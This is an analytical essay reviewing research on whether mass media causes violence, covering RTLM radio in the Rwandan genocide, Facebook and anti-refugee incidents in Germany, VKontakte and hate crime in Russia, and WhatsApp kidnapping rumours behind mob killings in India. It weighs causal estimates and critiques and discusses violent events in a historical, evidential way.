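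The spillover could also be an artefact of inaccurate maps. If the software misjudged a village's own signal, the signal in neighbouring villages would carry some of the missing information and would seem to have an effect. Yanagizawa-Drott calculated that errors of the size engineers have measured would alone produce a spillover coefficient of about 0.16. The 95 percent confidence interval for the estimated coefficient starts at 0.53, so map errors are unlikely to explain it.

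Individual violence had no such spillover, and this is the best clue to how the broadcasts worked. If listeners had mainly passed on the message and changed their neighbours' minds, ordinary civilians in nearby villages should have become more violent too. Only organized violence spread. Militia violence also barely rose at low levels of coverage and then increased sharply once most of a village could hear the station, as one would expect if some men join only when enough others do. (The confidence intervals here are wide.)

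Both patterns fit the view that propaganda works by coordinating people who already favour violence, which is mobilization rather than persuasion. From a broadcast they can learn what is about to happen and that others have heard the same call. Human Rights Watch reports that RTLM regularly accused its enemies of whatever its own side was about to do, so listeners learned to follow the accusations to find out what the extremist parties were planning.

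Killers also told the journalist Jean Hatzfeld that militia reinforcements arrived in vehicles from surrounding areas to lead the bigger operations. One called the outsiders' enthusiasm "the toughest pressure the organization put on us". Danning points out that the gacaca courts tried people where the crime took place. A militiaman who heard RTLM at home and drove to the next village to kill would therefore appear in the data as spillover, even if he recruited nobody there.

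Changed beliefs may still have played a part. Yanagizawa-Drott says that he cannot separate the two mechanisms, and ideas may spread faster within a militia than among farmers. The beliefs that changed need not have been about Tutsis. RTLM told listeners that the new government would not punish killing or looting, and that it would treat Hutus who refused to join in as accomplices of the enemy. Both claims were largely true, and believing them could lead a man to kill even if he hated his Tutsi neighbours no more than he had before the genocide.

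### Straus on reach, timing and recruitment

In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, the political scientist Scott Straus argues that the radio station RTLM had marginal effects, which depended on a wider campaign of violence. Popular accounts give the station, commonly nicknamed "radio machete", a much larger role.

His first piece of evidence is that the genocide was national but RTLM's signal probably wasn't. A Rwandan technician testified that the station had a 100-watt transmitter in the capital, Kigali, and a weaker one on Mount Muhe. (The government data that Yanagizawa-Drott used list the Muhe transmitter at 1,000 watts. If the technician was right, some villages that appear on the map as covered could not hear the station.) Straus also compared the dates on which violence began in about two-thirds of the communes with four possible versions of RTLM's range, and none fitted well.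 In the version based on the technician's testimony, most of the covered areas turned violent early, but so did many areas that the signal did not reach.

The timing of the content also complicates the claim that radio caused the killing. Most of the killing took place between 6 April and early May, while the most virulent broadcasts on record date from mid-May onwards. But the records are thin. Of the 34 broadcast transcripts Straus analysed, only four are known to come from the worst month, and eleven have no date. RTLM may have aired equally extreme broadcasts in April whose tapes nobody kept.

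Straus's interviews with perpetrators are harder to dismiss. In 2002 he surveyed 210 randomly selected prisoners in 15 prisons, all of whom had been convicted of taking part in the genocide and had confessed. Of the 176 who answered whether the radio had led them to take part in attacks, 85 percent said no. None named the radio as their most important reason for taking part. Most had joined after someone asked them face to face, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men going from house to house. Those who said the radio had not influenced them described the broadcasts as meant for the authorities.

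These answers are compatible with Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate. If a militia leader acted on a broadcast and recruited a farmer in a bar, the farmer could truthfully say that the radio had not led him to kill. The 15 percent who said that radio had led them to take part were more violent than the others and more often leaders, so they may have influenced many other people. Straus warns that the cause could run the other way, since the people most inclined to violence may have been the keenest listeners. Convicted killers may also misremember or lie about why they took part.

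Straus's evidence refutes the claim that radio was the main cause of the genocide, but it does not rule out that radio caused about 10 percent of participation. Straus concludes that RTLM set off some attacks in and around Kigali, coordinated elites and strengthened the hardliners' position. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), a later version of his argument, reaches the same conclusion.

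His point about context also survives. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), commenting on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's study, notes that an estimate of the station's effect cannot disprove the claim that broadcasts mattered only amid wider violence. Every village in the data went through the same coup and war, so the study can estimate how much radio reception added to the genocide but cannot show what the same programmes would have done in peacetime.

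### Danning on signals and listening

Gordon Danning, who wrote the critique while working for a free-speech organization, objects that radio coverage doesn't show who listened, and Yanagizawa-Drott had no data on listeners. Research in Zambia and Kenya suggests that people carried radios to the fields, played them in bars and markets, and shared them with neighbours. Much of Rwanda's farmland lies on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. Danning retells a story from Li (2004) about a militia member who spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he had heard. The map might show almost no coverage in his village, even though people there learned what was broadcast.

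Danning also finds it suspicious that 34 percent of households owned a radio when RTLM's signal reached only about 20 percent of the population, but people had bought radios to hear Radio Rwanda long before RTLM existed.

The objection weakens the 10 percent figure more than it weakens the finding of an effect. If people in villages with poor reception heard RTLM anyway, exposure differed less between villages than the map suggests, and the comparison would tend to understate the station's influence. The errors could create a false effect only if they were linked to violence in some other way. Danning suggests that the map could be wrong in a consistent direction because a government programme had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and the local terrain may have influenced which they chose. He has no evidence that this happened.

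For his second argument, Danning fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three quarters of the villages, used it to predict prosecutions in the rest, and repeated this with 100 random divisions of the data. Given two villages, the model identified the one with more prosecutions 64.4 percent of the time with the radio variable and 64.5 percent without it. For militia violence, both versions scored 63.7 percent. Danning argues that we should be less confident that a variable is a cause if including it doesn't improve predictions.

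That is fair, but the test could easily miss an effect of this size. A typical difference in reception changed participation by 12 or 13 percent, and participation varied between villages for many other reasons, so a real effect could leave their ranking almost unchanged. The test also looked only at each village's own reception, while most of the estimated effect on militia violence came from reception in neighbouring villages. Still, a chance finding would look much the same, so this result should lower confidence somewhat.

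Danning also cites a 2017 analysis by Nyseth Brehm, who compared whole communes and found no significant link between RTLM coverage and killing. Comparing communes loses the main advantage of using the hills, because differences between north and south could again hide an effect. An earlier study by Nyseth Brehm found that violence began sooner in communes with better coverage, which is some evidence against Straus's argument from timing.

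All three researchers, even Danning, agree that broadcasts helped coordinate some of the killers. They disagree about how many more people the station brought into the violence.

### What Rwanda had and most places lack

RTLM had state backing. The prime minister spoke on air, and listeners could reasonably take the station as the voice of the new government. By contrast, when the 5G rumour spread in Britain in 2020, the government and phone companies contradicted it, and the people who spread it had no power to give orders.

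Armed organizers were ready in every part of the country. They put up roadblocks, handed out weapons and led the attacks, so a listener willing to take part did not have to plan anything. Edgar Welch and Michael Whitty, by contrast, had to find their own targets and equipment.

Participants also expected to go unpunished, and often to profit. One killer told Hatzfeld that the work was more productive than raising crops and that "the taxmen ignored us". By contrast, Whitty went to prison for three years for burning one equipment box.

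Finally, refusing to take part was dangerous. RTLM's message was "kill or be killed", and the militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. In most other cases of violence after persuasive content, a person who does nothing is safe.

Because every village shared these conditions, Yanagizawa-Drott could not measure how much each contributed. He did find that full coverage had about half the effect where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary schooling was six percentage points higher, perhaps because people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. For individual violence, the effect was also weaker where Tutsis made up more of the population, possibly because attacking them seemed riskier.

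During the genocide, the commander of the UN peacekeepers, Roméo Dallaire, urged other countries to jam RTLM. The US Department of Defense estimated that jamming would cost about $4 million, and American officials decided against it. Yanagizawa-Drott argues that leaving the station on air did substantial human harm. But his estimate of 51,000 additional perpetrators compares the genocide as it happened with one in which RTLM never broadcast, and it assumes that the organizers would not have found a substitute. Jamming in mid-May would have come after most of the killing, and the government would still have had Radio Rwanda, the army and the men who recruited from house to house.

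## Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

More than a million refugees entered Germany in 2015 and 2016. The German government, unlike Rwanda's, opposed violence against them. Incidents against refugees still rose sharply and peaked after reports of sexual assaults by refugees in Cologne on New Year's Eve. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) tested whether Facebook contributed to these incidents. Müller and Schwarz first posted the study in 2017 and published it in 2021. The estimates below come from their May 2019 draft.

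The study uses 3,335 incidents recorded between January 2015 and February 2017 by two non-profit groups, the Amadeu Antonio Foundation and Pro Asyl. It refers to all of them as attacks, but only 534 (16 percent) were assaults on people. Another 225 were arson, and 2,226 were other damage to refugee homes, including graffiti. The rest were mostly incidents at demonstrations.

### Comparing towns in the same weeks

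Müller and Schwarz used the Facebook page of Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party, to estimate how much hostile content was circulating each week and how many people in each town were likely to see it. The AfD had more Facebook followers than any other German party. It let users post directly on its page and, unlike other parties, set out no rules of conduct.

Their weekly measure was the number of posts on that page containing the word "Flüchtling" (refugee), which ranged from 2 to 259. Their local measure was the number of people in a town who had posted, commented or liked something on the page, relative to the town's population. They found 93,806 such users and could identify a home town for 39,632 of them.

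Simply comparing towns would be misleading. About 95 percent of the incidents took place in the 80 percent of towns with at least one identified AfD page user, but those towns are probably larger and may have more far-right residents. Simply comparing weeks would also be misleading, because an attack can cause a burst of posts, and a news story can cause both attacks and posts.

Müller and Schwarz therefore combined the two. They tested whether incidents rose more in towns with many AfD page users than in other towns when the number of posts went up. The model, slightly simplified, is:

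incidents per refugee = β × (local users × posts that week) + controls + town effect + week effect

The town effect removes lasting differences between places, such as an established neo-Nazi scene. The week effect removes anything that raises or lowers incidents equally everywhere, such as a national news story. β measures the remaining extra rise in incidents in towns with more users.

The estimate of β was positive and unlikely to be due to chance. Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in AfD page use. The model predicts that incidents rise more from a calm week to a tense one in the city with more users, and that the gap between the two increases is 35 percent of the average rate. For assaults alone, the estimated gap is roughly 45 percent. There was no clear effect on incidents at demonstrations.

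### What the outages add

Towns with many AfD page users may simply be more hostile, and hostile people may react more strongly to bad news about refugees whether they get it from Facebook, television or a neighbour. The model's town and week effects do not account for this.

Facebook outages offer a way around the problem, much as hills that blocked radio signals did in Rwanda. During an outage, the town's residents are as hostile as before and can still watch television, but they can't see the posts. If incidents then stop rising with the number of posts, Facebook was probably part of the cause.

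Müller and Schwarz found press reports of eight major Facebook outages. There were about 40 percent fewer anti-refugee incidents in the weeks with outages than in other weeks, but anything else unusual about those weeks could have contributed to the difference. In a stricter test that compared towns within the same week, the usual link between posts, AfD users and incidents almost disappeared during outages, although this result was only marginally significant until Müller and Schwarz added more controls. The study also counts the whole week as an outage week, however short the disruption was, and a 40 percent fall over seven days would be a surprisingly large effect for an interruption of a few hours.

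Müller and Schwarz examined local internet problems reported to have lasted at least 24 hours, and selected 313 severe cases, each covering one town in one week. There were about 70 percent fewer anti-refugee incidents in those cases. Local users also posted and commented less on the AfD's Facebook page, which suggests that they did not all switch to their phones.

The 313 town-weeks are a very small sample for events this rare. The average town had 0.0067 incidents a week, so 313 town-weeks would normally contain about two. Even a count of zero would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. To check whether their result could be due to chance, Müller and Schwarz repeated their analysis with 500 sets of randomly chosen town-weeks in place of the real outages. The real outages gave a stronger result than 97 percent of the random sets. Müller and Schwarz also report similar results with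 a broader measure that covers more than 1,200 town-weeks, though those would normally contain only about eight incidents.

The size of the estimate is also a reason for caution. The internet outages appeared to reduce the link between posts and incidents by more than five times the strength of the link itself. Müller and Schwarz attribute this to outages cutting people off from social media completely, but sparse data seems a likelier explanation. The outages are decent evidence that Facebook had some effect, but they don't reliably show how large it was.

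### From percentages to incidents per town

All these percentages apply to a low starting rate. The data cover 4,466 municipalities, here called towns, averaging about 18,000 inhabitants. The table converts the estimates into incidents in an average town, but only approximately, because the study measured incidents relative to the number of refugees.

| | Incidents per 1,000 town-weeks | Average time between incidents |
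|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 6.7 | 2.9 years |
| 35 percent higher (tense weeks, more AfD page users) | 9.1 | 2.1 years |
| 40 percent lower (Facebook outage) | 4.0 | 4.8 years |
| 70 percent lower (internet outage) | 2.0 | 9.5 years |

Assaults were even rarer, at about one every 18 years in the average town. An increase of 45 percent would therefore mean one more assault in roughly 40 years' worth of tense weeks. A resident would not notice this, but it can add up across thousands of towns.

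In August 2018, The New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests* described a "landmark study that claims to prove" that Facebook makes communities more prone to racial violence. It reported about 50 percent more attacks wherever Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average, and The New Republic's *A new study links Facebook use to racial violence* repeated the number. A Marginal Revolution blog post, *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), pointed out that this number described differences between towns. The post argued that the more relevant figure was another that Müller and Schwarz had given the newspaper, that the effect "drove one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence".

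One-tenth is an attributable share, or about 330 of the 3,335 incidents, most of them presumably damage to property. The share is close to Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate for radio in Rwanda, but it applies to far less violence.

The one-tenth estimate is also hard to reconcile with the outage results. If Facebook accounted for a tenth of incidents, switching it off should prevent about a tenth of them, not 40 or 70 percent. The simplest explanation is that the outage estimates are too high. However, the one-tenth may cover only the effect of anti-refugee posts rather than everything on Facebook, and some attackers may have postponed attacks until the following week.

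Müller and Schwarz became more cautious over time. In the abstract of their 2018 draft, they wrote that outages "fully undo the correlation" between social media and hate crime. They kept this claim in the 2019 draft but added that social media does not cause crimes against refugees "out of thin air". By June 2020, they said in the abstract only that they had used the timing of outages, and concluded that social media "can act as a propagation mechanism" for violent crime. They did not claim in any of these versions that Facebook use in general makes a peaceful town violent.

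### Nutella and other objections

Facebook did not share data on how many people used it in each town, so Müller and Schwarz also estimated general use from Nutella's Facebook page. They worked out where 21,915 people who had interacted with the page lived. Techdirt joked in *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* (2018) that the study might equally show that eating Nutella leads to anti-refugee violence. Nieman Lab (2018) said the page was not "a totally terrible proxy", but noted that the study had cited its worldwide following as evidence of its popularity in Germany.

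Nutella is a useful comparison despite the joke. The number of AfD page users in a town might reflect local hostility to refugees, but the number of Nutella page users should not. Müller and Schwarz found similar results for both groups, which suggests that Facebook use itself matters. A better objection is that the numbers are tiny. The average town had about eight identified AfD page users and five Nutella users, so in a small place one more person with a public profile could change its ranking. As with the Rwandan radio map, though, such errors are more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one.

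The objection about hostile towns is more serious, and the outages only partly answer it. Müller and Schwarz also controlled for how towns with different characteristics responded to tense weeks, including votes for the AfD and the neo-Nazi party NPD, past murders by neo-Nazis, and newspaper sales. With all 29 characteristics included, the estimate fell by about a quarter but remained significant. Once they accounted for AfD page users, towns with more AfD voters saw no larger rise in incidents, which is hard to explain if the page users were only a sign of local support for the party.

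Some of their other checks are less informative. The link between posts and incidents was weaker in weeks when Brexit, Donald Trump's election or the European football championship took up public attention. The link would also weaken in those weeks if television were the cause, since such events distract people from refugees in every medium. Posts about Muslims, Jews or the European Union did not predict incidents, but some of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a link.

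The study has no data on whether the attackers in its thousands of incidents had seen an anti-refugee post or even had a Facebook account. By contrast, the New York Times story described one attacker, Denkhaus, from the town of Altena, whose phone data prosecutors had examined. Based on that data, they said he had isolated himself in an online world of fear and anger before turning to violence. The study's comparison of towns also cannot show whether attackers saw the posts themselves or were influenced by others who had.

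### A law that removed hateful posts

If hateful posts lead to more attacks, removing them should reduce attacks. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) provided a test. From January 2018, social media companies with more than two million users in Germany faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove illegal hate speech promptly after a complaint.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, first checked whether the law changed what people posted. They scored tweets about refugees with software that estimates how offensive readers would find them. After the law, the scores fell by 19 percent among the users who had been most offensive before it and by about 5 percent among AfD followers, compared with other users. (The data include only tweets that Twitter had not deleted, so the fall combines removals with any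 change in what people wrote.)

They then compared incidents before and after the law in towns with more and fewer AfD followers on Facebook. In the 2023 version by Jiménez Durán and colleagues, the data for 2016 to 2019 contain 10,081 incidents, including 1,693 assaults. Incidents fell by a further 1 percent after the law for each standard deviation of additional AfD followers per person.

That is a small effect. An average town had just over two incidents in the four years, so a 1 percent reduction would prevent one incident in about 180 years in such a town, or about 25 a year if it applied to the whole country. The size is unclear because earlier versions give nearly the same number in percentage points rather than percent. In a separate estimate, Jiménez Durán and colleagues compared Germany with a mix of 21 other countries, weighted to match its earlier record, and found a much larger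 reduction of about 250 hate crimes a year. This figure covers hate crimes against all groups, and it would also include the effect of anything else that changed in Germany at the time.

The main threat to the comparison between towns is that incidents were already falling. The data begin at the height of the wave, so places with a bigger surge might have seen larger declines even without the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found similar trends in towns with many and few AfD followers before the law, and their result held when they accounted for the number of refugees and the AfD's vote share. In the 2022 version, Schwarz, Jiménez Durán and Müller also found no significant fall in theft or drug crimes, so a general drop in crime in these towns probably doesn't explain the result. But the study has two authors in common with the original one and uses the same source of incident data and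 the same measure of local exposure, so a flaw in the data or the measure would affect both.

The fall in incidents was twice as large for those with several attackers as for those with one. In a long-running survey that questions the same people repeatedly, social media users' attitudes towards refugees did not improve compared with those of non-users, including among AfD supporters. Both findings suggest that the law made it harder for people who were already hostile to find each other and plan an attack. If so, the posts it removed had contributed to attacks more by mobilizing people than by persuading them.

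### Prior hostility in Russian cities

A study of VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook, tested more directly whether the effect depends on how hostile people already are. Pavel Durov founded VK in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and at first people could join only by invitation through a student forum. His fellow students joined early, followed by their friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university while Durov was there therefore had more VK users long afterwards.

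Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues used this accident as a natural experiment in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019, revised 2024). Some cities may always have sent more students, so they controlled for the number from each city who were several years older or younger than Durov. They counted victims of hate crimes from 2007 to 2015 and measured earlier hostility by each city's 2003 vote for Rodina, a nationalist and xenophobic party.

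Ten percent more VK users led to about 22 percent more hate crime in cities where Rodina had done best, but had no detectable effect in cities where it had done worst. Across all cities, Bursztyn and colleagues found no consistent average effect, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. As in Germany, the results were stronger for crimes with several attackers. Even in the most nationalist cities, VK use did not predict more hate crime in 2004 to 2006, before the site had spread, but the crime records for those years are incomplete.

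The nine-year period is an advantage over the German study. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that changes over short periods could occur because attackers shift their crimes to times with more xenophobic content, without committing more of them. Shifting crimes by a few days or weeks would make little difference to a nine-year count.

Bursztyn and colleagues also found evidence of persuasion, which the study of the German law did not. Many people will not admit to hostility, so the researchers gave respondents a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. A random half of the lists included a statement about feeling "annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities", so the difference between the two groups' averages shows the share of people who agreed with it. Where VK use was 10 percent higher, that share was 9.5 percentage points higher. The estimate is imprecise, but if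 it is roughly right, VK made people more xenophobic in general while increasing hate crime only where nationalism was already strong.

This supports the view that prior hostility is a condition for violence. However, chance helped determine which cities had more VK users, but not which cities voted for Rodina. The cities that voted for Rodina may also have had more organized gangs, for example, and the gangs could be the real condition.

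Müller and Schwarz's study of Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States fits the same pattern. Bursztyn and colleagues note that Trump's tweets had their effect in places that already had nationalist groups. Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the American analysis in *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* and confirmed its main result, a 32 percent rise in hate crimes for each standard deviation of additional Twitter use. Their replication makes a calculation error in that study unlikely, but it does not cover the German study or its analysis of outages.

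## Child-kidnapping rumours and mob killings in India

In 2017 and 2018, crowds in many parts of India attacked strangers they took for child kidnappers. Messages on WhatsApp, which had about 200 million users in the country, warned of gangs that stole children and sold their organs. By the most detailed count, the crowds killed 33 people in 18 months. The Indian evidence consists of detailed accounts of a few killings and little systematic comparison between places, whereas Müller and Schwarz had data on thousands of German towns but knew almost nothing about any single attacker.

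### Rainpada, 1 July 2018

The deadliest attack in that count took place in Rainpada, a farming village of about 900 people in the hills of Dhule district, in western Maharashtra state. Stories about kidnappers had circulated in the district for some time. One video showed photographs of rows of dead children, and Scroll.in reports that its Hindi voiceover claimed the police had found them in a container with their kidneys and livers missing. The photographs were real but showed victims of a 2013 chemical attack in Syria, according to the Pulitzer Center. A taxi driver in Dhule city had been receiving the video for more than a year.

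On 29 June a Marathi television channel uploaded a newer video, this one about the area itself, claiming that men in traditional clothes had tried to abduct an infant near Sakre, where the nearest police station was. In Frontline's *Lynching of nomads in Maharashtra*, a police officer blames some of the violence on that video.

Two days later, five men from the Nath Panthi Davari Gosavi, a nomadic community that lives mostly on alms, arrived by bus for the weekly market. According to police, they gave a young girl a biscuit. Villagers asked the men who they were and where they had come from, and then began to beat them. The men hid in a stream, but the crowd dragged them out and chased them into Rainpada.

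Vishwas Gangurde, a mason who was on his way to work, told Scroll.in that he and one other man pushed the five into the village office, locked the door and called the police. (The police say the crowd dragged them in.) The attackers called in people from nearby villages, who came on motorbikes with sticks and stones. Gangurde put the crowd at 2,000 or more, while the police and neighbouring villagers put it at 200 to 400. The crowd broke into the office and beat the five men to death. Frontline reports that police arrested 27 people, mainly from other villages.

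Accounts of the police response conflict. Gangurde says that five or six officers came nearly two hours after his call and found the victims still alive, but that the crowd attacked the officers too. According to the Pulitzer Center, officers arrived almost an hour after setting out, too late to save anyone. The police had already been sending out WhatsApp messages and newspaper notices for six weeks, saying that there were no gangs of kidnappers.

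A court eventually sentenced seven men to life imprisonment. Modak reports in The Indian Express that the judge attributed the carnage to a "looming environment of fear" created by rumours. But a criminal court has to decide who killed the men, and doesn't have to establish what the killers would have done if they had never heard the rumour.

The best evidence on that point is that the nomads were not new to the area. In Firstpost's *Dhule lynching*, the district's police chief says that they came regularly, that villagers knew this, and that the attack puzzled him. One victim's widow said nothing like it had happened to them before. Local opinion of the nomads had presumably not changed much that summer, while the rumour had become much more widespread. Without the rumour, the five men would very probably have collected some grain and left, so the attributable share for this one event is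 close to 100 percent. But the rumour was not enough by itself, since it had also gone viral in Solapur, the victims' home district, where the head of their village said there had been no such attacks.

### Counting the dead

No official tally exists, so journalists made their own from news reports. The most detailed is IndiaSpend's *Child-lifting rumours caused 69 mob attacks, 33 deaths in last 18 months* (2018), which cross-checked reports in India's English-language press. BBC's *Social media rumours in India* used a stricter method, searching more than 30 million English-language articles for keywords and checking each incident against at least two other reputable sources. It counted only fatal attacks, but included those linked to any social media rumour. Gaon Connection's *Child-lifters don’t exist, say the police. So, why these mob lynchings?* and Scroll.in give later totals.

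| Count | Period | Attacks | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaSpend | January 2017 to 5 July 2018 | 69 | 33 |
| BBC | Two years to July 2018 | 23 (fatal only) | 31 |
| Gaon Connection | 2017 to 2019 | 106 | 35 |
| Scroll.in | Since 2012 | 87 | 44 |

The two later totals contradict each other, since the longer period has fewer attacks and more deaths. For 2017 and early 2018, 33 is the best figure for kidnapping rumours, but it is probably a little low. IndiaSpend's yearly figures add up to 35. IndiaSpend also lists only two attacks in the eastern state of Jharkhand, but a state inquiry mentioned two other lynchings there a week earlier, according to The Caravan's *A Jharkhand government probe into 2017 lynchings* (2019). The total also depends on which rumours are counted. The Hindu describes a crowd of 300 in Maharashtra that killed two men from another nomadic community after rumours about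 thieves, and IndiaSpend's figures for the state cannot include these deaths.

Most of the attacks killed nobody. Five of the 33 deaths happened in Rainpada, seven in the two Jharkhand attacks and two in one attack in Assam, in the northeast. The other 19 victims died in at most 19 attacks, so at most 23 of the 69 attacks were fatal.

IndiaSpend attributes 77 percent of the attacks to false stories on social media, and names WhatsApp as the source in 28 percent. These figures depend on what newspapers reported about each case. Dey recalls in *A rumour, a lynching in India and a long wait for justice* that the federal government said at the time that there was no evidence linking the killings to online rumours. Because the counts include only violent cases, they can't show how often the rumour led to violence.

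### Why people believed it

The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed the best-known rule about rumours in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947):

R ~ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence is. Because the rule multiplies i by a, there should be no rumour if either is zero. People do not pass on rumours about things that don't matter to them or that they can easily check.

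Rainpada fits the rule because parents care greatly about their children's safety, and the village had no police station that could quickly settle whether a stranger was dangerous. But almost any rumour fits if researchers judge importance and ambiguity only after it has spread. As a rough test, we can compare where the attacks happened with where kidnapping was a bigger problem, and mostly the two didn't match. Uttar Pradesh and Delhi ranked first and third in India for recorded child abductions, but IndiaSpend found no attacks in either, while Jharkhand ranked 19th and had the most deaths. The test is weak because attacks are a poor measure of how much people talked about the rumours, and many families never report a kidnapping.

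Allport and Postman also studied how rumours change, by having one person describe a picture to the next, who passed the description on. Details dropped out, the remaining ones became more prominent, and the story shifted towards what people expected. Forwarding a video on WhatsApp doesn't alter it, so these changes have to come from editing and captions. The BBC traced one widely shared clip, in which a man on a motorbike snatches a boy, to a safety film by a Pakistani child welfare group. In the original, the man returns the boy and holds up a sign about kidnappings in Karachi. Someone cut the ending, and accompanying messages said the kidnapping had happened in Bangalore. The Pulitzer Center reports that the fact-checking site BOOM exposed the edit in May 2017, but the clip went viral again a year later.

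In *Improvised News* (1966), the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani described rumour as collective problem-solving. When official news does not satisfy people in an unclear situation, they pool what they know and try to work out what is going on. He objected to treating rumour as a message that decays as it travels.

Motiram, a farmer from a village near Rainpada, told Scroll.in that local television had warned of kidnappers and withdrawn the warning a few days later. But it also showed suspected kidnappers being beaten elsewhere, and some viewers concluded that nobody would have beaten them unless the rumour was partly true. These viewers were treating attacks caused by the rumour as evidence for it. Motiram also said that only educated young people in the area used WhatsApp and that others heard by word of mouth. Much of the messages' effect was therefore probably spillover to people who hadn't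 seen them, as with RTLM's broadcasts in Rwanda.

Shibutani's account is less convincing about what happened once the five men were behind a locked door. They could not kidnap anyone there, the police were on their way, and Gangurde was asking the crowd to wait. One victim's mother said her son had been carrying his identity papers. A crowd trying to solve a problem could have asked for identification or waited for the police. Shibutani partly allowed for this, since he thought intense excitement makes people less critical of what they hear. That might explain why the crowd still believed the men were kidnappers, but not why it chose to kill them.

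### Did the rumour cause the violence or excuse it?

In *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001), a comparison of about 150 riots, the political scientist Donald Horowitz found that rumours of aggression by the target group regularly come first. They often describe secret outrages, such as poisoned wells or mutilated bodies, which are hard to disprove. Horowitz argued that these rumours spread because they suit people who are already inclined to attack. If the other side has struck first or is about to, violence becomes self-defence. (The false claim about the Southport attacker, which preceded riots in England in 2024, also described an outrage by an outsider.)

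Paul Brass, who spent decades studying Hindu-Muslim riots in India, put more weight on organizers. In *Theft of an Idol* (1997) and later work, he described networks of politicians, activists and local toughs who keep tension alive and turn a minor incident into a riot when it suits them. He thought blaming riots on rumours and spontaneous anger often hides the role these people played.

The accounts disagree about what would happen without the rumour. For Allport, Postman and Shibutani, a rumour creates a belief that people would not otherwise have, so stopping it could prevent violence. In Horowitz's account, people who already want to attack may find another justification, and in Brass's, organizers will supply one.

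Rainpada gives Horowitz's view some support. The rumour was about hidden crimes against children, and some local farmers resented the nomads. One asked Scroll.in what work "those people" really had there. But the same farmer said that his community gave them grain, and the nomads had visited for years without being attacked. This resentment doesn't look much like a desire for violence that lacked only an excuse.

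The people who came later may have been different. Gangurde described many of them as young and drunk, with nothing better to do. They had not seen anyone hand a biscuit to a girl, and they arrived after others had declared the victims guilty. Both sides of the argument may therefore be right about different people in the crowd. It seems plausible that the rumour caused the first beating by frightening people who lived nearby, and then made later arrivals feel permitted to commit violence that some of them enjoyed.

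Brass's account fits less well here, because the published reports identify no organizer and no one who gained from the deaths. A criminologist told IndiaSpend that vested interests were clearly orchestrating the wider wave, but the article gives no evidence for this.

Other killings fit his view better. On 18 May 2017, crowds in Jharkhand killed seven men in two villages. The state inquiry concluded that in Nagadih, one of the villages, land brokers had used the kidnapping rumour as cover for killing rivals. The Caravan found that the inquiry disclosed no evidence for this and had spoken to no independent witnesses there. In Shobhapur, the other village, residents described a crowd of 500 to 1,000 around a settlement of about 50 families, with groups posted to keep police reinforcements out, which suggests the attack was organized. An activist also said that one of the accused was a business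 rival of the victims, who were Muslim cattle traders, but the inquiry did not pursue this claim.

*What lynchings sparked by rumours of child lifting tell us* (Vardhan, 2020) describes a killing in Madhya Pradesh in which the men accused of spreading the rumour owed the victims money. Police arrested a local politician accused of leading the crowd. Vardhan considers the case unusual and writes that people who spread such rumours generally lack even a petty motive.

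The rumour mattered even where somebody used it cynically. A land broker who wants a rival dead can hire a killer, but he can't get hundreds of neighbours to join in without a story that most of them believe.

### The Great Fear of 1789

Historians have had the same argument about the Great Fear, a panic that spread through the French countryside in the summer of 1789. Peasants heard that brigands, perhaps in the pay of nobles, were coming to destroy the harvest. They armed themselves, and in some places attacked the local lord's château and burned the records of what they owed him.

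In a 2025 article in *Nature*, the physicist Stefano Zapperi and colleagues modelled the panic as an epidemic, using historical records of when it reached each place and maps of the roads of the time. The rumour spread along the road network much as an infection would. It was more likely to take hold where wheat was expensive and literacy was higher, and where landlords needed written titles to prove their rights. The researchers take this as evidence that the peasants had economic and political reasons to revolt, and were not simply panicking.

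In France, the rumour seems to have given many peasants an excuse for something they already had reason to do, since burning a title might free them from a payment. The crowd at Rainpada had no comparable reason to kill five beggars. The finding about literacy is also some evidence against the idea that rumours thrive on ignorance, although literate places may have differed in other ways, such as having more trade and travellers. Like the Indian counts, the French data can't show what any particular rioter believed.

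### Prejudice or credulity

Indian officials mostly blamed naive users. The Pulitzer Center quotes Brijesh Singh, a senior cybercrime officer in Maharashtra, describing the problem as a 4G smartphone with "an idiot holding it". LSE's *Prejudice rather than digital illiteracy behind the spread of fake news* (2019) summarizes a study in which Shakuntala Banaji and Ram Bhat instead blame widespread hatred and distrust of groups such as Muslims and Dalits (people at the bottom of the caste system). Banaji and Bhat analysed forwarded messages and held interviews and focus groups with urban and rural users, both literate and illiterate. They found that the messages worked together with stereotypes already common in families, conversation and the news.

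An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that the normalization of vigilante violence is more worrying than WhatsApp, citing the killings of people suspected of harming cows. IndiaSpend quotes the lawyer Swaraj Barooah, who asked whether the attacks would have been acceptable if the rumours had been true. People who believe a man is a kidnapper have a reason to call the police. To kill him, they must also think that it is up to them to punish him, or at least that they won't be punished for it.

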